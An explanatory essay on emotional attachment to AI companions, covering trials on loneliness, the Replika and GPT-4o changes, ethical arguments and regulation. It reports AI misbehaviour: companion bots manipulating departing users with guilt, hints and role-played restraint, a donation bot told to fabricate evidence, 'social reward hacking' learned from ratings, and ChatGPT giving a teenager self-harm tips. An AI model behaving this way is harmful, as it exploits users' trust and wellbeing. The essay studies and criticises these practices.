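### Random assignment and heavy use

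The random assignment most clearly affected how much time people spent with the chatbot. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Part of the difference may be because listening to a reply takes longer than reading it.

For the other outcomes, Fang and colleagues compared the groups while holding daily time constant. People with the engaging voice ended 0.11 points less dependent than people who typed, and people with the neutral voice ended 0.07 points less dependent. Both voice groups were also less lonely, by 0.03 to 0.04 points. These effects are small. Even the 0.11-point difference is only about 15% of the typical spread in dependence scores.

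Holding time constant also weakens the comparison, because the version people used affected how long they talked. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is unusually keen, but six minutes is typical with the engaging voice, so comparing these two people loses the balance that random assignment created. The adjustment also leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping people talking. Dependence rose by 0.10 for each unit of daily time. If the unit is a minute, as the paper's graphs suggest, the extra 1.8 minutes with the engaging voice would go with about 0.18 points more dependence, which would outweigh its 0.11-point advantage.

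The voices were also an imperfect test of warmth. An automated classifier found empathetic replies in 47% of the text version's messages, 43% of the engaging voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's, so the supposedly plain text version was at least as supportive as the voice designed to be engaging.

In the MIT trial, with time held constant, people given personal questions ended slightly lonelier (by 0.03 points) but less dependent (by 0.06) than people who chose their own topics. In the UK trial, emotional conversations increased reliance. The comparison groups may explain the difference, since the UK control group debated policy while the MIT participants who chose their own topics could ask for whatever help they needed. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence than free choice was. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people come to rely on a chatbot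 for advice and decisions more than for comfort.

People who talked longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The researchers did not assign how long people talked, so this is a correlation. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for what happened during the month. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

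Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all groups. Everyone used a chatbot, so its effect can't be separated from that of holidays or the season. The UK trial did randomly assign friendliness, and found that it had no average effect on emotional or social health.

### A stranger, a chatbot or a journal

In a trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC), the psychologists Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with Sam, a bot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal, to control for the effect of having a daily routine.

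The students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15. Those who had texted a person had become less lonely. Those who had talked to Sam were about as lonely as the journal writers, although they were in a less negative mood after a chat than the journal writers were after an entry.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than those of the human partners. In the experiments on perceived responsiveness, supportive replies made people feel closer to a chatbot. The UBC result suggests that feeling supported during a conversation isn't enough to make someone less lonely in general. Li's explanation is that people also need to give support, and the students showed Sam much less empathy than they showed each other.

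Other differences between a student and a bot could explain the result. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs had briefly met in person before they started texting. A fellow student can also suggest a study group or a party, and a third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end. To test Li's explanation, researchers could compare two versions of Sam, one of which sometimes asks the student for comfort or advice.

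Few students kept talking to Sam after the study, so probably few had become attached to it. The average student was also rarely lonely to begin with. Dunn thinks companions might still help people with less company, such as isolated older adults.

### Relief in the moment

Chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a short time. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after each daily session with a chatbot. Their average rating was 36.6 before a session and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. The chatbot helped more than they had expected. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring.

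This finding is compatible with the UBC result, because loneliness would fall after every session but not over two weeks if the relief wore off by the next day. Some of the drop might also come from asking people to rate their loneliness before and after chatting, since they can guess what the researchers hope to see.

A chatbot could also make people lonelier even if they don't become attached to it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. Their loneliness dropped slightly after two weeks without AI, and the drop was still there two weeks after they had started using it again. During the break they spent more time socialising and met more people in person, and some asked others for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or a day, so expecting the break to do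 them good may have affected their answers.

### Confiding in a companion

Neither trial studied people who had chosen an AI companion for themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. The Stanford-led team measured wellbeing with six questions on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

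Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "partner". By either measure, people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing than others who used them equally intensively. The same was true of people whose donated chat histories contained more companionship.

The gap also depended on how much people confided in the chatbot. For people whose main reason was companionship, the published regression gives the following estimate:

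wellbeing gap = −0.28 − 0.38 × d

Here d is how far a person's self-disclosure is above average, in standard deviations. At average disclosure, companionship users score 0.28 points lower than other users. They score 0.66 points lower at one standard deviation above average and 0.10 points higher at one below, so companionship users who disclosed little were doing about as well as other users.

Confiding might make people feel worse, but people who already feel worse might also confide more. Of the highly personal conversations in the donated chats, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts, and many of these users were probably unwell before they started chatting. The pattern was also weaker, and no longer reliable, when the researchers identified companionship users from their descriptions of the relationship.

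People with few close ties were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but that companionship did not appear to make up for the missing ties. The link between a small social network and low wellbeing was about as strong among companionship users as among others.

*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long survey by most of the same researchers, found that people who answered again had mostly kept their chatbot habits. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at first were later more likely to use them for companionship and to confide in them. People who engaged more heavily with chatbots at follow-up tended to spend less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower wellbeing.

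The association is small. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation less of that time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of only about 0.02 standard deviations by this route. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at once, so the order of events is unclear. Someone who had just lost a close friend might have been unhappy, had less company and turned to a chatbot as a result.

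Researchers at Aalto University in Finland interviewed 18 active users of AI companions, who often said they had started during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. The team also found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in comparison groups' posts. The Replika users' posts also increasingly concerned their relationships.

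*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, for better or worse. This may explain why results differ so much, but the MIT trial gives the idea mixed support. Personal conversations reduced socialising among people who already did little of it, as the idea predicts. But the engaging voice lowered dependence most among people who were already the most dependent, which is the opposite of amplification.

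### The Replika update

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. A companion that had flirted with its user the day before now replied "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the original version.

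De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the update as a natural experiment. They also surveyed 120 Replika users about imagined losses, asking them to rate from 0 to 100 whether they would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning. To separate grief from annoyance, they asked about disappointment and frustration first, so that people would not express those feelings in their mourning ratings. Average mourning was 74.8 for a pet, 64.0 for Replika and 46.6 for a favourite brand. The losses were imagined, and people may predict their own grief badly.

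To study reactions to the real update, the researchers collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, written in January and February 2023, and used a language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, but total posts also quadrupled, so the share of negative posts is more informative. The researchers compared the change in that share with the change over the same weeks of 2022, in case posts are always more negative in February, and with the change around an ordinary update in June 2023, in case any update causes complaints.

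| Event | Change in the share of negative posts |
|---|---|
| Removal of erotic role-play, February 2023 | +11 percentage points |
| Same weeks of 2022 | −1 |
| Another Replika update, June 2023 | −4 |

Subtracting each comparison leaves a rise of 12 or 15 points that neither the season nor updates in general can explain.

But a negative post does not necessarily express grief. The researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness, 60 connected it with changes to the companion and 40 with losing the companion. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Many people were angry as customers, whether or not they were also grieving, and posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

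*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later version of the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, that covers 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. In this version, the share of negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38% after the update, while the earlier daily counts imply a rise from about 25% to 38%. Because the starting figures differ, the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

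### Coldness without the real update

The real update changed several things at once. It removed a feature people had paid for, and users complained that their companions' personalities had changed too. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. In one version, the companion became cold and rejected the user's attempts to spend time together but was otherwise the same. In the other, the companion didn't change. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original companion. These are the average mourning scores out of 100.

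| After the update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The companion's name, app and owner stayed the same, so the rise from 8.5 to 50.6 must come from the change in its manner. This is the best evidence that people can mourn a personality while they still have the service. The option to restore the old companion reduced the mourning but did not eliminate it. People whose companion hadn't changed mourned slightly more when they had this option, possibly because it made them suspect a hidden change.

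In another experiment, with 302 users, people who imagined that their companion had become better at understanding them scored 21.4 for mourning, compared with 13.9 if nothing changed. The score rose to 40.0 among people who read that a more capable companion was now in love with over 600 other users, even though they agreed, on average, that the update was a technical improvement. A company can therefore upset users by improving an agent if the change affects what they believe about the relationship.

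These scores measure how people think they would react to a change described in a few sentences. An average of 50.6 is only the middle of the scale, so many of the users did not expect to mourn much.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed access to GPT-4o for most users. Boles reports that the new model was said to be colder and less inclined to flatter. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials within hours of the change. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o".

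OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model and later set 13 February 2026 as its final shutdown date. According to The Decoder, Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found people mourning the model much as they would a dead friend. Fortune (2026) reports that as the date approached, some users tried to set up their own version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface.

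In the study that Boles describes, negative posts about ChatGPT rose from 20% to 33% after the change, about half the rise for Replika. This fits the idea that bonds are more common among users of apps designed for companionship. But the updates also differed, since OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance and Replika's users had no warning. Among posts expressing attachment-related loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. The researchers counted words such as "depressed" and did not assess anyone clinically.

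### A personality or a service?

Some users seem to have been attached to the chatbot's character rather than to ChatGPT as a service. When the model changed inside the same app, some said that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Those who tried to rebuild GPT-4o outside the app were willing to give up the service to keep the character. This resembles Ainsworth's requirement that nobody else can replace the partner.

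*What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, summarizes a Media Lab study with similar findings from five online communities. Many users in the study distinguish the companion from the company and the model that run it. Some believe that the companion still exists but that the company has trapped or censored it, and they try to bring it back using old chats. Users' distress depended more on how they interpreted the change than on what had technically happened. Believing that a loss is reversible may therefore keep some people from accepting it. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, however, having an actual way to restore a cold companion reduced mourning.

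People can also protest a change to something they are not attached to. De Freitas and colleagues mention the backlash when Coca-Cola changed its recipe. Someone who liked GPT-4o's prose or had built a work routine around it had a good reason to sign a petition. Protest is better evidence of attachment when people say they turned to that particular agent for comfort, and better still if a substitute does not help.

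An agent's personality is also hard to separate from its shared history with the user. After an update, Skipper might be brisk but still remember Colin's letter from the hospital, or he might be as cheerful as ever but forget everything Colin has told him. Many of the people Chen and colleagues interviewed feared the loss of memory. Researchers could test which matters more by letting people use an agent for several months and then changing its manner, its memory, both or neither, with a promise to restore it afterwards.

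Reddit posts cannot show how many users have such a bond. The 12,793 posts about Replika came from 3,784 people, equal to about 0.15% of the app's active users, whom De Freitas and colleagues put at about 2.5 million. The posters were probably also unusually attached. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2,000 of an agent's 100,000 users are attached to it. If half of those 2,000 post after an update, and one in 200 of the others do, there will be 1,000 attached posters and 490 others. Two thirds of the posters would be attached, compared with 2% of all users.

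The comparisons with 2022 and with another update don't solve this problem, because the forums attract keen users in every year. They do support the claim that the change upset people on these forums. De Freitas expects the average user to react less strongly. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how to end such relationships safely, mentions "grief comparable to human loss" among users, but it concerns people whose relationships had ended, so the comparison cannot be extended to everyone who uses a companion app. A company could estimate how common such grief is by surveying a random sample of its users, including those who never post, before and after it changes a model.

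## Is it wrong to design agents so that people become attached to them?

Users may grieve when a company changes their chatbot without the company having wronged them, just as a dog's death can cause its owner grief without the breeder being to blame. A design can also be wrong without measurable harm, for instance if it works by tricking people. Philosophers were arguing about whether such designs are wrong when robot pets went on sale around 2000, and most of their arguments apply to chatbots.

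### Feelings the agent may not have

In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that lonely older people can gain much from a robot companion only if they believe, at some level, that it cares about them. He concluded that a designer who relies on this belief does wrong, even if the owner is happier, because the belief is false and people ought to see the world as it is.

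The American philosopher Daniel Dennett worried more about harm to society. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), he compared AI that passes for human to counterfeit money, which damages the trust everyone depends on.

The usual reply is that users know they are talking to a machine. Colin, the bus driver, knows that Skipper is a chatbot. This answers Dennett fairly well, provided that the agent doesn't pose as a person. It answers Sparrow less well, because someone can know that an agent is a machine and still be wrong about whether it cares. In the UK trial, a month with a warm version made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious.

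Sparrow's argument therefore depends on whether the comfort comes from the false belief. People cry over novels without believing that the characters exist, and some users of companion apps say they enjoy the conversations as play. If Colin would find Skipper just as comforting once he was convinced that it feels nothing, he isn't relying on a delusion. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of attached users a persuasive explanation of how the agent produces its replies, then comparing how much comfort the two halves get from the agent.

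Nobody can prove that a language model feels nothing, but this doesn't excuse a designer who makes it say that it loves its users. A car dealer who says that a car has never been in a crash, without having checked, is dishonest even if the claim turns out to be true. "I've missed you" is harmless in a story that the user has asked for, but misleading as an answer to someone who sincerely asks whether the agent missed them.

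### Bonds with one side exposed

Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist, made a different objection in a 2012 essay on the dangers of one-way emotional bonds with robots. People become fond even of simple machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, which feel nothing in return. The bond can hurt owners, and whoever controls the robot could exploit it to influence them, for example by having the robot recommend products.

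The philosopher John Danaher defends friendship with robots in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). Critics say that a robot cannot be a true friend because it has no goodwill towards anyone. Danaher replies that people know their human friends' goodwill only through what those friends say and do. If a robot consistently behaved like a friend, people would have the same grounds for calling it one. He adds that even a robot that was not a true friend could be useful or enjoyable company without replacing human friends.

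The two disagree about whether friendship requires an inner life, but Scheutz's worry about power doesn't depend on the answer. Even if Danaher is right and Skipper is a real friend, Skipper's maker can rewrite his character overnight, raise the price of talking to him or have him promote a brand of insurance. A human friend can also change or leave, but no company owns that friend. The objection is that a company controls something a user depends on and has few duties towards that user. One-sidedness alone is not the problem, since people love football clubs and dead poets without coming to harm.

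### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companies that earn money from subscriptions or advertising usually gain when people stay longer. They exploit users if they use people's fondness or good manners to discourage them from leaving once they have decided to go. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) helps identify such cases by distinguishing rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents things in ways likely to make people's decisions worse. Manipulation is wrong in itself because it fails to respect people's judgement, although other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong.

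Replies to goodbyes are a good place to look for manipulation, because the user has just decided to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 such replies from each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges with the companion, it sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now", though the paper's summary calls these "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

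| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers' headline figure, that 37.4% of replies were manipulative, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, lowers it to 31.2%. The figure also depends on a strict standard for manipulation. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. Without this type, at least a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative. Some of these implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and others described physically holding the user back.

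The replies aren't proof that anyone planned them. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover will probably object to a goodbye. But Flourish's result shows that a companion can avoid such replies, so companies choose whether to allow them.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. The software then made them send a farewell, and Jessie gave either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. People could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the five replies or a neutral one, and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

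| Reply to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Inclined to give up the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

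All five replies kept people longer, but for less than a minute and a half on average. The paper claims up to 14 times as much engagement, which roughly fits the number of messages, but time rose about sixfold. The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of manipulation, because the ordinary goodbye ended the conversation while the other replies invited an answer. An honest question, such as whether to save a recipe, might also have kept people for a while.

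The researchers also asked why people stayed. The hint made them curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time, which supports the charge of manipulation. Of 250 people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, even to the version of Jessie that had role-played grabbing their arm.

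In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't require a bond. The results show that companies can exploit curiosity and good manners, but not whether attachment makes users easier to keep in a conversation. Attached users might find it harder to leave a companion that pleads, or they might be used to the pleading and ignore it.

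Competition may not eliminate the most effective tactic. People who read the hint found it more manipulative than others found the neutral reply, but they were no more inclined to give up the app.

### An agent that asks for money

A company could also use an agent's personality to influence what people buy or give. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Bots of Persuasion* with a chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each of its eight versions was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 people talked to one version for three minutes and then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

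Donations did not differ reliably between the eight versions (p = 0.07). The pessimistic versions raised slightly more than the optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and explained only about 1% of the variation in gifts. People who met a pessimistic Alex felt clearly worse afterwards and thought Alex was less competent and less trustworthy.

Some of the personalities were also hard to recognize. In a check with 193 other people, 89% correctly identified Alex as optimistic or pessimistic, but only 59% could tell whether it was authoritative or submissive. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an authoritative manner raises more money.

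Genç and colleagues warn that designers could use a gloomy manner to exploit people's emotions. Their data are only weak evidence for this. Feeling close to Alex was a better predictor of generosity, and each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with about €1 more. But generous people may feel closer to anyone who asks for help, and three minutes is too short to become attached. A better test would have people use an agent for a month, then randomly choose whether the request comes from that agent or from an unfamiliar one.

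Alex's methods also raise an ethical problem that doesn't depend on its personality. The prompt for every version included an instruction to make up realistic data and stories. A request supported by made-up evidence would be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even from a cheerful agent, because it misrepresents the facts.

### How training can favour bonding

An agent can exploit users even if nobody planned for it to. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that researchers trying to make AI do what people want usually treat those wants as fixed, but a long relationship with an agent can change them. Socioaffective alignment means designing an agent to serve the user's goals while accounting for how the agent and the user influence each other over time.

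The danger they describe is "social reward hacking", in which an agent uses social cues to earn a short-term reward, such as a good rating or a longer conversation, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. Developers often train language models partly on ratings. People compare replies, and the training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. In a common version of the method, the ideal result for any two replies to the same message is:

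new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

The odds are the probability of the first reply divided by that of the second, d is how much higher people rate the first, and β sets how firmly the training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a model answers 1 in 20 farewells with a clingy reply and the rest with a plain one, so the odds are 1/19. If people rate the clingy reply 0.5 points higher and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, to 7.8. The model would then give the clingy reply about 89% of the time without anyone having told it to.

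The ratings don't measure how a model affects users over the following month. In the UK trial, the warm versions' early lead in engagement shrank over the month, and the warm versions did not improve people's emotional health on average. A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overvalue warmth. But ratings would not push a model to become ever warmer, because users preferred the moderately warm version to the warmest one.

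The choice of reward also affects which replies an agent learns. If real users responded as people did in the farewell experiments, rewarding time spent would favour all five manipulative replies. Rewarding approval would probably discourage the reply in which the agent grabs the user's arm, which people disliked, but might well leave the one hinting that there is one more thing to say.

Developers can choose better rewards, for example by asking users after several weeks whether the agent has been good for them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide what to aim for. Suppose Skipper notices that Colin hasn't spoken to his daughter for a month. It could talk about darts, as Colin wants, or urge him to ring her. Urging him might be better for Colin, but it also lets a company decide what is good for him. The researchers suggest helping users notice patterns in the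 relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. This standard is sensible, but Skipper may already have influenced how Colin reflects. Asking him at the start what he wants from Skipper, and reminding him later, would partly avoid the problem.

### Adults, children and people in crisis

Companies and users can answer all of these objections by saying that adults are free to choose their own companions. People may already enter bad marriages, join strict religious orders or spend every weekend on a hobby. The 2024 UK poll found that many people disapprove of relationships with AI, but disapproval is not a good enough reason to stop others from having them. A ban would also take comfort away from isolated people who have few other sources of it.

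The argument from choice holds only if people know what they are choosing. Someone who downloads an app for the crosswords cannot easily foresee missing it badly six months later, and may come to want the conversations even while enjoying them less. That is a reason to warn people and make leaving easy. The argument also doesn't justify manipulating users who try to say goodbye, because respecting people's choices includes respecting their decision to log off.

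The argument is much weaker for children, who have less experience of relationships and are less able to judge when someone is using them. Adults already make many such choices for them, so the dispute is mostly about how much to restrict. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which the governor vetoed, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Such a restriction protects children from the worst conversations, but it could also deprive them of useful tools, because it is hard to guarantee that a chatbot will never say something harmful.

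An adult who can normally choose a companion may be unable to judge its advice during a crisis. Temporary intervention is easier to justify than a permanent restriction because the person will probably be grateful later. But to detect a crisis, a company has to scan everyone's conversations. Alerting parents could save a teenager's life, but a teenager with a violent father might stop confiding in anyone.

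Governments weigh these considerations differently. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence"), Xin Yanyan (2026) of Fudan University compares the laws of New York and California with a draft of China's rules. Xin argues that the American laws leave the relationship up to the user and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide risk, whereas China's approach treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the design.

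### A study app that missed its pupil

Suppose Amina, who is 13, revises chemistry on an app with a cartoon owl called Pip. After she skips four days, she gets the message "I missed you! I was sad you didn't come." This is close to existing practice. In an analysis of a 2025 bill on companion chatbots, the California Legislature described chatbots that message inactive users with lines like "I miss you" to make them feel guilty.

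Pip almost certainly did not miss Amina, and the designer has no evidence that it did. Amina probably knows this, but the message is meant to make her feel that she has let Pip down, so it works only to the extent that she treats Pip's sadness as real. A message such as "Your test is on Thursday. Shall we do ten minutes on acids?" would give her a true and relevant reason to come back. The sad message is manipulation by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if it exploits her guilt in a way that makes her decision worse.

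The designer might reply that the decision is better, because Amina will pass her test. Teachers and parents sometimes use guilt for the same purpose. This defence holds only if the message serves her learning rather than the app's usage figures. If Pip also says it is sad when she has finished the course, or when she has revised enough and needs to sleep, the message is not for her benefit. If the company chooses its messages by how many children open them, it may end up using the saddest ones without anyone having decided to make children feel guilty.

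Scheutz's worry about power is less serious here, since Amina could switch to another app without losing much. It would become serious if she also told Pip about being bullied. Parental consent helps only partly, because a mother who agrees to daily reminders has not necessarily agreed to an owl that makes her daughter feel responsible for its happiness. The easiest solution is to keep Pip's jokes and encouragement and remove its claims to be hurt. Pip can then make revision more pleasant without making it harder for Amina to stop.

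### The rules in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly regulated particular features of these agents and have not tried to ban attachment itself.

| Rule | Design features covered | Users protected |
|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | Reminders that the agent is not human, at the start and at least every three hours; a procedure for responding to suicidal users | Everyone |
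| California, SB 243 | Notice that the agent is AI if people could mistake it for a human; a suicide-prevention procedure | Everyone |
| California, SB 243, further duties | Break reminders every three hours; measures against sexual content | Users known to be minors |
| California, SB 1119 | Time limits; alerts to parents about self-harm | Minors |
| EU AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm; notice that the agent is AI, unless this is obvious | Everyone |
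| China, Interim Measures | Inducing emotional dependence; obstructing exit; reminders every two hours | Everyone |
| China, Interim Measures, further duties | Virtual partners and relatives; parental controls | Minors |

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by features that encourage a bond, namely remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law does not restrict these features, but a company that combines them must provide the reminders and the procedure for suicidal users.

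California's first law on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but has no exemption for education. Before the governor signed it, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that "study buddy" chatbots offering emotional support could count as companions. If Pip counts as one, Amina should see a break reminder every three hours, but the law doesn't prevent Pip from saying it was sad.

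Reminders like these address Dennett's concern more than Sparrow's, because users learn from them that the agent is a machine but not whether it cares about them. Reminders shown every three hours also reach only people who talk for far longer than the few minutes a day typical in the MIT trial.

California added a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), it sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

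The EU's AI Act restricts manipulation but sets a high threshold. Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that significantly impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with a similar requirement of harm. A companion that repeatedly talked an isolated person out of seeing friends might qualify, but one that kept someone chatting for another 82 seconds hardly would.

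China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, go furthest in regulating design. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, shows that they cover several of the practices discussed above. Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence and damage real relationships (Article 8), or make replacing social contact a goal of the service (Article 10). When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them from leaving (Article 19). This seems to prohibit most of the manipulative farewells. Providers must also announce in advance that a service is closing, if they can (Article 20), which gives attached users time to prepare.

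Study services are exempt only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so Pip's sadness could bring the app under the rules. Amina would then need a parent's consent, because she is under 14. Pip could still be a cartoon owl, but not a virtual brother or boyfriend, which the rules forbid for all minors.

The Chinese rules have drawbacks too. Providers must act on signs of excessive dependence, which researchers struggle to measure, and looking for them means monitoring private conversations. Article 8 also bans content that goes against "socialist core values", so the rules that protect users also extend political control over what they can discuss. The fines are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, in cases that harm someone's life or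 health, although the authorities can also order a service to stop.

Some developers have set their own rules. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to say that they should support users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should care whether people who rely on it have other sources of support. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

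These policies cover things that SB 243 leaves out, such as whether an agent encourages people to see their friends. But a company can change its policy at any time, and users generally cannot enforce it. Under SB 243, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.
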